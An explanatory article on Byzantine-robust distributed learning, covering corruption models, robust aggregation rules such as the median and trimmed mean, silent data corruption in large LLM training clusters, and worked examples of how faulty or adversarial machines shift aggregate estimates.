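# Compromised and truthful machines in distributed learning: how corruption models determine what robust estimators can guarantee

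## How a server estimates from the replies of many machines

Distributed learning uses many computers at once to fit one statistical model. A central computer, the server, sends the current model to the others. Each of them does a calculation on its own share of the data and replies with the result, and the server combines the replies into a better model. Engineers build such systems when the data or the model is too big for one computer, or when the data belong to people or institutions that will not hand them over.

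In most designs, the server sees only the replies, which are lists of numbers, and not the data or calculations behind them. A reply from a machine with a faulty chip, or from one under an attacker's control, can therefore look much like any other. Researchers have looked for ways to combine replies that still give a usable estimate when some of them are wrong. Every theorem about such a method assumes a corruption model, which states what the bad machines can do, how many there are, and how and when an adversary or chance picks them. The remaining machines are honest, meaning they follow the protocol on their true data and report the result.

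### Where such systems run

The largest examples are in data centres. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains language models on about 100,000 graphics processors, divided into groups of several thousand. One company owns all of the hardware. Each group trains a copy of the model on its own part of the data, and after every step the groups add up their results. In the theory, each whole group counts as one "machine".

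Phones are a different case, because the data belong to the phones' owners. Google introduced federated learning in 2016 to train on such data without collecting them. Each phone did its calculation locally and sent back only the result. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri have both used models trained this way. In Google's newest production system, phones instead upload their training data in encrypted form, and protected servers run the training program. A tampered phone can still supply false data to this system, but it can no longer falsify the calculation.

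Hospitals use federated learning with far fewer participants. Four US cancer centres have begun eight pilot projects on a shared platform. According to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, each centre trains a model on roughly 70% of its de-identified records behind its own firewall and sends the model's weights to a central location. It then gets the merged model back and tests it on the other 30%. The US National Cancer Institute funds another group of four centres that combine locally trained add-ons to a medical language model (NCI, 2026). In a group of four, one bad participant makes up a quarter of the total.

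The most open runs accept volunteers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report training a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. No central server is on the training path; machines that hold the same part of the model average their weights among themselves. The theory is simplest for systems with a server, which Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, call "distributed". They call systems without a server "decentralized", but warn that some authors use the two words the other way round.

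### The basic loop

Let $m$ be the number of machines and $n$ the number of data points on each. A vector $w$ of $d$ numbers describes the model, and a loss function $\ell(w; z)$ measures how badly the model $w$ fits a data point $z$. In the standard statistical setting all $nm$ points are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the goal is the parameter with the smallest expected loss:

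$$w^* = \arg\min_w F(w), \qquad F(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w; z)].$$

Nobody can compute $F$, because nobody knows the distribution. Machine $i$ can compute the average loss on its own points $z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,n}$:

$$F_i(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(w; z_{i,j}).$$

Training then proceeds in rounds.

1. The server broadcasts the current parameter $w_t$ to all machines.
2. Each honest machine computes the gradient $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$, the vector that points in the direction in which its local loss rises fastest, and sends it back.
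3. The server combines the replies into one vector, $g = A(g_1, \dots, g_m)$. The function $A$ is the aggregation rule.
4. The server takes a step of size $\eta$ downhill, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g$, and the next round begins.

This is ordinary gradient descent with a replaceable rule $A$. A scheme that needs less communication uses a single round, in which every machine sends the minimiser of its own $F_i$ and the server combines the $m$ estimates. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that a machine needs many more samples than the model has parameters before its own estimate is useful, and a phone rarely has that many. Gradients remain usable when $n$ is only of the same order as $d$.

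In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume that the server is reliable, though they note that standard replication techniques could remove this single point of failure. They also assume that rounds are synchronous, so the server can tell when a reply is missing and substitute a default value.

Of the $m$ machines, $f$ are corrupted, so the corrupted fraction is $\alpha = f/m$. The letters $m$, $n$ and $\alpha$ follow Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) still uses them. Blanchard and colleagues instead write $n$ for the number of machines, and *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) swaps $m$ and $n$, using $n$ for machines and $m$ for samples.

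### Mean estimation, the simplest case

Suppose the server only wants the mean $\mu$ of the distribution. This looks like a different and easier problem, but it is the same one with a particular loss. Take $\ell(w; z) = \|w - z\|^2$. Expanding the square around $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|w - z\|^2 = \|w - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z - \mu\|^2.$$

The second term does not depend on $w$, so the minimiser is $w^* = \mu$. If $\bar z_i$ is the mean of machine $i$'s own points, its gradient is $2(w - \bar z_i)$. A server that averages these gradients and takes one step of size $1/2$ reaches the mean of all $nm$ points from any starting point.

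Conversely, step 3 of the general loop is a problem of estimating a mean, because the server needs the true gradient $\nabla F(w_t)$ in each round and every honest reply is a noisy measurement of it based on $n$ samples. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that robust learning from gradients and robust mean estimation are equivalent, which is why so much of the theory deals with means rather than neural networks. Learning is still more complicated than estimating a single mean, because the machines reuse the same data in every round. The errors in different rounds therefore depend on each other, so Yin and colleagues need bounds that hold for all values of $w$ at once.

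When every machine is honest, the size of the error follows from two divisions. Let $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z - \mu\|^2$ be the variance of a single data point. The mean of $n$ independent points has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the average of $m$ independent means has variance $\sigma^2/(nm)$. The typical error is the square root of that,

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 points on each of 100 machines, one machine's estimate is off by about 0.1 and the average of all 100 by about 0.01. If each of the $d$ coordinates has variance 1, the error of the average becomes $\sqrt{d/(nm)}$. Chen and colleagues note that, without extra structure such as sparsity, no method can achieve a smaller order of error, even with all the data in one place and no faults. Spreading the data over honest machines therefore does not reduce accuracy, and an error of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is the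 standard for judging a robust method.

### Average, median and trimmed mean

Write $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the replies, whether they are gradients or estimates, and $x_{i,k}$ for the $k$-th coordinate of reply $i$. The **average** is

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i.$$

The **coordinate-wise median** treats each coordinate separately and takes the middle value:

$$\mathrm{med}(x_1, \dots, x_m)_k = \mathrm{med}\{x_{1,k}, \dots, x_{m,k}\}.$$

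The **β-trimmed mean**, for a chosen $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2, sorts the values in each coordinate, discards the largest $\beta m$ and the smallest $\beta m$, and averages the rest. If $U_k$ is the set of machines whose values survive in coordinate $k$, then

$$\mathrm{trmean}_\beta(x_1, \dots, x_m)_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{i \in U_k} x_{i,k}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the average, and as $\beta$ approaches 1/2 it approaches the median. The guarantees apply only if $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$, so the server needs an upper bound on the corrupted fraction before it can choose $\beta$, whereas the median has no parameter to set.

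Suppose five machines each send the server a single number. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the fifth sends 50. The average of all five is 10.84, while the median is 1.1. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.2$ drops 0.9 and 50 and also gives 1.1. The honest machines' average is 1.05, so the median and the trimmed mean are each off by 0.05, and this error would be the same if the fifth machine sent 50 million.

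The average minimises the sum of squared distances to the replies, so each reply pulls on it in proportion to its distance. The median minimises the sum of absolute distances, so each reply pulls equally hard however far away it is. The median and the trimmed mean are both robust aggregation rules, meaning that a minority of bad replies can move their output only a limited distance.

The median can introduce error even when every machine is truthful, because it estimates the middle of the distribution of replies, which is not the mean if the distribution is skewed. Each reply averages $n$ points, which removes most of the skew, and Yin and colleagues bound the effect of the rest by a term of order $1/n$. With 100 samples on each of 100 machines, that term is the same order as $1/\sqrt{nm}$. With 100 samples on each of 10,000 machines, it can be ten times larger than $1/\sqrt{nm}$, ignoring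 constants, which cancels much of the benefit of having so many machines.

### How one reply controls the average

In the example the fifth machine dragged the average to an arbitrary place. An adversary who knows the other replies can do better and pick the place. Say the target is some vector $u$. The corrupted machine sends

$$x_m = m u - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} x_i,$$

and the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} x_i + m u - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} x_i\right) = u.$$

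To make the five-machine average equal −3, the fifth machine sends $5 \times (-3) - 4.2 = -19.2$. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one bad machine can likewise control any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with non-zero weights, so weighting the machines unequally does not help. Setting the bad machine's weight to zero would help, but the server would already have to know which machine is bad.

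This argument needs a reply of unlimited size. Yang and colleagues observe that the required message grows with $m$ and so becomes easy to spot. A server could also cap the size of replies. If no reply is longer than $R$, replacing one moves the average by at most $2R/m$. A similar method was used to train Covenant-72B, a language model trained over the internet with open participation (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). A validator scores each participant's update by how much it lowers the loss on small batches of data, selects the contributors for the round, and rescales their updates relative to the median length. The participants then take a plain average of the rescaled updates.

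A cap removes the worst case, but bad replies of ordinary size can still lower accuracy. In 2018 Yin and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 40 simulated machines, two of which had every label $y$ replaced by $9 - y$. Those two machines sent gradients of moderate size. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

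### What a guarantee consists of

A result such as "the trimmed mean is robust" is incomplete until it specifies a corruption model, a target and an error bound.

In most of this literature, the corruption model allows up to $f$ Byzantine machines, which may send any message. It also includes assumptions about the honest machines, for instance that their data all come from one distribution.

The target is what the server is trying to estimate, and there are two common choices. Yin and colleagues aim at the true parameter $w^*$. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, like Allouah and colleagues before them, aim to minimise the average loss of the honest machines,

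$$F_H(w) = \frac{1}{m-f}\sum_{i \in H} F_i(w),$$

where $H$ is the set of honest machines. If all honest data come from one distribution, the two targets nearly coincide. If hospitals treat different patients there may be no single true parameter, and $F_H$ is the natural thing to aim at. Either way the corrupted machines' data drop out of the target, even though the server does not know whose data those are.

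The error bound can take several forms. For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$\|w_T - w^*\| \le \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\right)^T \|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{2}{\lambda}\Delta,$$

where $\lambda$ and $L$ are lower and upper limits on how sharply the loss $F$ curves. The first term is the distance left over from the starting point, and it shrinks geometrically with more rounds. The second does not shrink, because $\Delta$ reflects how accurately the server can estimate a gradient from these replies. It depends on $n$, $m$ and the trimming level, and with no corruption and no trimming it returns to order $1/\sqrt{nm}$, up to factors in the dimension and logarithms. For neural networks, whose loss surfaces have many valleys, a bound on the distance to the best parameter is usually out of reach. Allouah and colleagues instead require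 an output $\hat w$ with $\|\nabla F_H(\hat w)\|^2 \le \varepsilon$, a point where the honest loss is almost flat.

An error bound that holds under any corruption is easy to get. Yin and colleagues mention a server that always outputs zero, whatever the machines send. No adversary can affect it, but its error is $\|w^*\|$ however much data there is. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in serious work. According to the same paper, standard proof techniques for median-based methods show only that the server's output is as accurate as that of one honest machine. That is an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ even when $\alpha = 0$, so the guarantee does not improve as machines are added.

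Robustness and accuracy therefore have to appear in one statement. Allouah and colleagues do this at the level of the aggregation rule. They call a rule $A$ $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for all possible replies and every set $S$ of $m - f$ machines that might be the honest ones,

$$\|\bar x_S - A(x_1, \dots, x_m)\|^2 \le \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}_S,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the replies from $S$ and $\mathrm{Var}_S$ is their variance, the mean squared distance of those replies from $\bar x_S$. In words, the output must lie close to the honest average, and "close" is relative to how much the honest replies differ among themselves. Bareilles and colleagues take the smallest $\kappa$ that works as a rule's robustness coefficient, which gives a single number for comparing rules.

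The plain average fails this test for any $f \ge 1$ because one bad reply can make the left side arbitrarily large while the right side stays fixed. The always-zero rule also fails. If the honest replies cluster tightly around a point far from zero, the left side is large and the right side is close to zero, so no finite $\kappa$ works. The median and the trimmed mean, with $\beta = \alpha$, pass as long as fewer than half of the machines are corrupted.

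## Machines that fail without intent: crashes, delays and silent miscalculation

A single arbitrary reply can ruin a plain average, but most faults are ordinary and unintentional. Machines stop, fall behind or get a sum wrong. How much protection a server needs against these benign faults depends largely on whether it can detect them.

### What the server can see

In a **crash**, a machine stops and sends nothing more. In an **omission**, it keeps running but some of its replies never arrive. A **straggler** sends correct replies late. **Silent data corruption** is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without any error signal, so the machine sends wrong numbers on time and in the right format.

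A clock and a list of machines are enough to notice a crash, an omission or a straggler. Neither reveals a miscalculated gradient.

Walter and Suri, in *The Customizable Fault/Error Model for Dependable Distributed Systems*, describe an older scheme that arranges faults in nested classes. Crashes are near the centre, omissions and late replies are further out, and the outermost class, "arbitrary" faults, includes everything else. A chip that multiplies wrongly therefore belongs to the same class as an attacker, because its fault fits none of the milder classes.

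Walter and Suri classify faults by whether a receiver can detect them on its own. Suppose a message should contain 50 and the receivers accept anything from 0 to 100. A faulty machine sends 30 to one receiver and 70 to another. Both receivers accept what they get, and they can discover the fault only by comparing values. Walter and Suri call only the detectable faults benign, whereas in the wider sense a benign fault is any failure without intent, including one that produces wrong values. They also point out that extra checks can move a fault from one class to another. For instance, if the server rejects every reply that contains an infinite number, a miscalculation that produces one has the same effect as a missing reply.

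### When a missing reply causes bias

Suppose only $k$ of the $m$ replies arrive. If the reason for the losses has nothing to do with the data, the surviving replies are still a fair sample, and their average has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nk}} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 points on each of 100 machines, losing ten machines raises the error from 0.0100 to 0.0105, and losing 50 raises it to 0.0141. This holds even if the failures are clustered, as when a power cut takes out a whole rack, provided the clusters are unrelated to the data.

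The server must divide by $k$. If it fills the gaps with zeros and divides by $m$, it shrinks the average by a factor of $k/m$, which only shortens a gradient step but biases an estimate of a mean.

A worse bias appears when the slow machines hold different data. Let a share $q$ of the machines be slow, with mean $\mu_s$ on their data, and let the fast ones have mean $\mu_f$. The overall mean is $(1-q)\mu_f + q\mu_s$, but a server that stops waiting for the slow machines estimates $\mu_f$. It is off by

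$$q\,(\mu_s - \mu_f),$$

and neither more machines nor more data per machine will reduce this. If a fifth of the phones in a system are old and slow, and their owners' data average 2 while everyone else's average 1, the right answer is 1.2 and the server settles on 1.0. Every machine in the example is honest.

In a data centre, the operator can assign data to machines at random, so a slow machine's data does not differ systematically from the rest. Phones and hospitals come with their own data, so the assumption that slow machines hold similar data needs justification. The server can avoid the bias by waiting for the slow machines, which takes longer, or by giving the same data to several machines and using the fastest copy. Finding the slow machines also takes work. *GUARD*, which presents a monitoring system for large training clusters, reports that the usual health checks test whether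 a machine functions correctly and often miss one that has only slowed down.

### How often large training runs meet these faults

Meta trained Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). Hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, according to Meta's report, cited in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Nearly all of these failures were visible. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions over a 54-day snapshot to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts this at 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions, which implies a total of about 430. Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

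Those counts include only the faults that somebody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic search at ByteDance, where a detector ran inside production training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 had visibly caused the training run to fail. The rate is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. Meta's six interruptions in roughly 21 million GPU-hours come to one per 3.5 million. The comparison is loose because the hardware differs, but a count of interruptions will be too low if most incidents don't interrupt training.

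Testing chips before deployment does not solve the problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a second ByteDance group, examines 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the defects, and 40% surfaced around a year after deployment, which suggests ageing. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Many of the faults depend on the exact operation and even on the magnitude of the inputs. When the group replayed the workload that had first exposed the fault, some GPUs gave wrong results every time and others about once in a hundred million replays.

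In Meta's 100,000-GPU system, each group of GPUs counts as one machine, so a few bad chips can corrupt a much larger fraction of the machines than of the chips. If there were 25 groups, a single defective chip could spoil one reply in 25, which makes the corrupted fraction $\alpha$ 4%.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

Most research on silent corruption simulates it. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerator chips each) that a cloud provider had pulled from service because they miscalculated. They paired each with a healthy node and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and the healthy nodes produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

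Errors accumulate during training, which makes it hard to tell a large fault from a small one that has grown. The experiment therefore compared the nodes at three levels.

At the finest level, the researchers compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block, the two main components of a language model's layers, between a faulty node and a healthy one. They then replaced the faulty node's output with the healthy node's before the next block began. Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors in this setting. On the worst node, about 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on others fewer than one in a billion were. Errors came in bursts, separated by long stretches without any. On one node, the average relative error among the wrong values peaked at about $10^{13}$. A relative error can be that large partly because the correct value is close to zero.

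At the next level they let errors run through a whole training step, compared the gradients, and then reset the faulty node's weights to the healthy ones. If $g$ is the correct gradient and $g'$ the faulty one, their measure was the worst value over all steps of

$$\frac{\|g' - g\|}{\|g\|}.$$

The gradient error reached 5.1% on the worst node and stayed below 2% on most. The huge errors inside the calculation had mostly disappeared from the gradient that a node would send to the server. If one machine in 100 sends a gradient with a 5.1% error, and the honest gradients have similar lengths, the plain average moves by about 0.05% of that length.

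At the third level, Ma and colleagues corrected nothing. During pre-training, the loss on the faulty nodes was almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One node made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model began to drift too. The drift was about equally fast on most nodes, regardless of how often they made errors, so Ma and colleagues attribute its speed mainly to the shape of the loss surface, where a small change sends training down a different path. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, also links the damage to how stable training is and to the region of the loss surface.

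A faulty node can produce different weights without making the model perform worse. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. On most faulty nodes it did about as well as on healthy ones, and its answers changed no more than they did when a healthy node shuffled the data differently. But on one task the loss spiked on several nodes. Most of the models recovered, but on one node the spike came near the end of fine-tuning, and the final model answered no questions correctly, compared with 91% for the healthy node and 56% for the model before fine-tuning.

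These experiments ran each model entirely on one bad node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large cluster. But they may also understate the problem, because the constant comparisons slowed the chips, and the faults became rarer under the lighter load.

### Which errors fade and which persist

Real faults strike when and where they please, so researchers who want to compare one location with another have to inject errors themselves. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits inside matrix multiplications on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. A computer stores a number in a form of scientific notation, and the exponent bits set its scale. Flipping exponent bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

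$$2^{2^j},$$

which is a factor of 2 for the lowest bit, 256 for $j = 3$ and about $10^{38}$ for $j = 7$. This is how one flipped bit can produce an extreme value.

The harm depended heavily on how often faults occurred. In their smallest model, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with one in every ten, and 4.33 with one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, the effect vanished. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, found the same pattern for permanent defects. They simulated faults in the circuit design of a real GPU, recorded the resulting error patterns, and replayed them on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of small language models. Depending on the number format and model size, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a predictive accuracy within 1% of normal. Faults that occurred in at most one step in a hundred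 did no measurable harm by that standard.

Some of the harmful runs crashed or produced visible spikes in the loss. Others settled at a higher loss without any alarm, and some followed a normal-looking loss curve while their weights drifted away. Models from this last group still scored somewhat lower on separate language tests, so a normal loss curve is weak evidence that the hardware was sound.

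The studies disagree about where a fault does most damage. Altenbernd and colleagues saw lasting harm almost exclusively from faults in the backward pass, the part of each step that computes the gradient. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found persistent damage from faults in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. The attention mechanism of a language model compares "query" and "key" vectors to set how much each word draws on the others, then mixes "value" vectors in those proportions. Errors in the values, or in the feed-forward blocks, caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. The mechanism converts the scores from these comparisons into proportions that add up to one, so even a very wrong score produces proportions that look ordinary,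 and the model keeps learning from the wrong words.

The results probably disagree because the studies introduced different faults. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted one small part of a chip, while Xia and colleagues flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers at a time. None of the models in these studies had more than 1.3 billion parameters, so it is too early to rank the vulnerable parts of the largest models.

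Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the final calculation of the weight gradients did little harm. They attribute this partly to averaging, because 15 healthy GPUs dilute the error of one. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, since in ordinary data-parallel training it dilutes every error in a machine's gradient, including one that began in the forward pass. An early error also spreads through the later calculations and so corrupts more of the gradient.

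If one machine returns an infinite value, the average is infinite too. Many training programs guard against large gradients by clipping, which multiplies any gradient $g$ longer than a threshold $\tau$ by $\tau/\|g\|$. When $\|g\|$ is infinite, this factor is zero. Altenbernd and colleagues note that in a distributed run, one such reply would waste the work of every machine in that round.

### Why recomputation catches a fault but not a lie

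A machine can check for a transient fault by running the same calculation twice and comparing the results. Let $p$ be the probability that the fault occurs during one execution. If the two executions fail independently, both fail with probability $p^2$, and the comparison misses the error only if the two wrong results are identical. For $p = 1/1000$, the probability of an undetected error is at most one in a million.

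Doing everything twice would double the computation, so practical schemes repeat only selected steps. Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the model's updates and redo the last step only when that size jumps suddenly. Monitoring added about 1% to the running time. In the 350-million-parameter model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.25 to 3.37, and the redo brought it back to 3.25. However, the researchers switched the faults off during each redo, whereas a real defect would still be present.

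Xia and colleagues always recompute the queries and keys, because errors there are hard to spot later, and compare short fingerprints of the two results. They also monitor for unusual magnitudes elsewhere in the forward pass and rescale the gradients to make bit flips less harmful. Together, these measures slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another, and kept training on course under faults that made the unprotected models diverge. Recomputation alone hardly improved the final loss when each fault affected ten numbers, presumably because it covers only one of the places where errors arise.

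ByteDance's detector gets much of its recomputation free. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and Lei and colleagues compare the two versions. For matrix products they add a checksum. If $C = AB$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$C\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}),$$

and the right-hand side is far cheaper to compute than the product itself. Ma and colleagues had found such checksums unreliable. Lei and colleagues made them work by taking the sums before the chip rounds its results to low precision. Comparing repeated results caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings caught the other six, at a total cost of 0.86% in speed.

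All 18 incidents came from lasting defects, but repeating a computation on the same chip can still detect them because the defects are erratic. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Repetition would miss a chip that gave the same wrong answer every time it received the same input. Catching that error requires comparison with a different chip, as Zheng and colleagues do when they replay a suspect stretch of training on two halves of a cluster.

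A compromised machine can behave like the perfectly consistent chip by sending a false gradient and repeating it when the server asks again. In the calculation above, the second failure is then certain given the first, and the two wrong results always match. The self-checks are even easier to defeat, because the machine runs them itself and can report that they passed.

### Between a crash and an attack

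Neither of the simple corruption models fits a machine that miscalculates. The crash model assumes that every reply that arrives is correct, so it permits a plain average, but a single infinite value makes that average useless. The Byzantine model covers everything a broken chip could do, but also much that it almost certainly will not do.

The difference shows up even when all the errors are of moderate size. Suppose $f$ machines each add an error of length $s$ to their replies. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, their typical effect on the mean of all $m$ replies is

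$$\frac{s\sqrt{f}}{m}, \quad\text{whereas errors that all point the same way move it by}\quad \frac{sf}{m}.$$

If ten of 100 machines each return an error of size $s$, the average typically shifts by about $0.03s$ when the errors are independent with mean zero, and by $0.1s$ when they all point in the same direction. An adversary can align the errors and keep pushing in the same direction round after round, but there is no reason to expect hardware faults to do so.

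Zheng and colleagues assume that defective GPUs are rare and independent, and that at least one of the copies they compare is healthy. They acknowledge that their method cannot settle a case in which every copy is wrong in the same way, and they then fall back on machines known to be good. Walter and Suri argue more generally that treating all faults as benign is too optimistic and treating them all as malicious is too pessimistic, and that designers should state how many of each kind they expect.

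An intermediate model like this depends on the assumption that machines fail independently. Chips from one production batch could share a defect, and faulty software can reach every machine at once. ByteDance's detector caught a bug in the training program that looked just like silent corruption. Hardware errors also may not average out to zero, since a bit flip in a small gradient is more likely to enlarge it than to shrink it. An operator who cannot rule out these problems can still use a guarantee for Byzantine machines, which holds whatever the cause of the wrong reply, but has to accept an error bound that allows for coordinated attacks.

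## Machines that return adversarial replies

An attacker who controls a machine can choose its error based on the other machines' replies, which a faulty chip is unlikely to do. The standard corruption model for such machines predates distributed learning and comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wanted computers to keep working when some of their parts send conflicting information.

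"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes generals of the Byzantine army who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on a plan, but some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while traitors "may do anything they wish", and a procedure counts as a solution only if it works whatever the traitors do. A Byzantine machine corresponds to a traitor, and an adversary can make it send any message.

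Blanchard and colleagues carried the model over to machine learning in 2017. In their version, each honest machine sends an independent, unbiased estimate of the true gradient, and up to $f$ of the $m$ machines send arbitrary vectors instead. The bad machines have access to the server's aggregation rule and the other machines' replies, and they can cooperate. The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and biased local data among the causes of bad replies, as well as attackers.

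This corruption model has hardly changed since. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) makes the same assumptions about the adversary. In that system each machine also reports its loss, so a Byzantine machine can falsify the loss too.

### What the adversary can do

The model gives an attacker several powers, though a real attacker may have only some of them. The most basic is the ability to send replies with arbitrary content, which alone can ruin a plain average.

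Moving the average to a chosen target also requires knowing what the other machines are sending. Chen and colleagues assume the adversary knows all the data in the system, the programs on the machines and the server, and the random numbers the server draws. The adversary can use the random numbers to defeat a server that averages a random subset of the replies, because they reveal which replies the server will use. Keeping the numbers secret would not help much, because if three of ten machines are bad and the server picks four replies at random, it picks at least one bad reply five times out of six.

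Collusion allows attacks that no single machine could carry out. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate this with a server that selects the reply with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Suppose seven honest replies lie close to 10 and add up to 70. Of three colluding machines, two send 1000 each and the third sends 230. The average of all ten replies is 230, and the total squared distance is smallest at the average, so the server selects 230. A lone bad machine could not do this, because the server would select its reply only if it lay near the honest ones.

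The adversary can also react to earlier rounds, since it sees every model that the server broadcasts. In Chen and colleagues' version of the Byzantine model, the adversary can take over a different set of machines in each round, whereas *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) keeps the set fixed throughout training.

When machines communicate directly, a Byzantine machine can send different messages to different peers. *Finite-time Guarantees for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed State Estimation with Noisy Measurements* (Su and Shahrampour, 2018) models this ability in a network without a server. The ability is useless against a single trusted server, because each machine then sends one reply to one recipient.

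### What the model excludes

The adversary cannot corrupt the server, which could otherwise ignore the replies and broadcast any model.

The adversary also cannot alter what honest machines send. Lamport and colleagues assume that messages arrive intact and that the recipient knows who sent them. They count link failures, which do occur in practice, together with machine failures towards the number a system can survive, because a recipient cannot tell the two apart.

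A limit on $f$ gives little protection if the adversary can register fake machines. If seven honest phones take part and three attackers each register under three names, nine of the server's 16 participants are bad. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some identification. This is easy for four hospitals but harder for a training run that accepts volunteers over the internet.

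### Ten machines, three of them bad

Seven honest machines report 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, which average 10.0. Three more machines are bad, and the server has to estimate the honest average from the replies it receives.

| The three bad machines send | Average | Median | Trimmed mean, three values off each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1000 each | 307 | 10.15 | 10.15 |
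| 10.3 each | 10.09 | 10.15 | 10.15 |

If the bad machines send 1000, the total is 3,070 and the average is 307. The median of ten numbers is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, here 10.1 and 10.2. The trimmed mean discards 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9 at the bottom and the three 1000s at the top, which leaves

$$\frac{10.0 + 10.1 + 10.2 + 10.3}{4} = 10.15.$$

If they send 10.3 instead, the total is 100.9 and the average is 10.09. The fifth and sixth values are still 10.1 and 10.2. Trimming removes three of the four replies of 10.3 and leaves the same four numbers as before, so both robust rules again give 10.15.

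The adversary cannot push either rule any higher. Blanchard and colleagues note that the median of more than $2f$ numbers lies between honest values. Su and Shahrampour prove that the trimmed mean is a weighted average of honest values in which no machine has a weight above $1/(m-2f)$. That limit is 1/4 in this example, so the trimmed mean cannot exceed the average of the four highest honest values, 10.15.

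Against the moderate replies, the plain average is the most accurate of the three. The robust rules do worse because they discard honest low values and keep false high ones. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, can do even worse. It selects the reply with the smallest total squared distance to its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours. When the bad machines send 1000, Krum selects a value between 9.9 and 10.1. When they send 10.3, they form a tight cluster with the honest machine that also sent 10.3, and Krum selects either 10.2 or 10.3, which tie for the smallest total.

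A server can easily reject a reply of 1000, but 10.3 is harder to reject because an honest machine also sent that value. Three identical replies might look suspicious, but the compromised machines could send 10.25, 10.28 and 10.3 instead and produce the same median. The resulting bias of 0.15 is about twice the typical random error in the average of seven honest replies, which is about 0.08 given their standard deviation of about 0.2.

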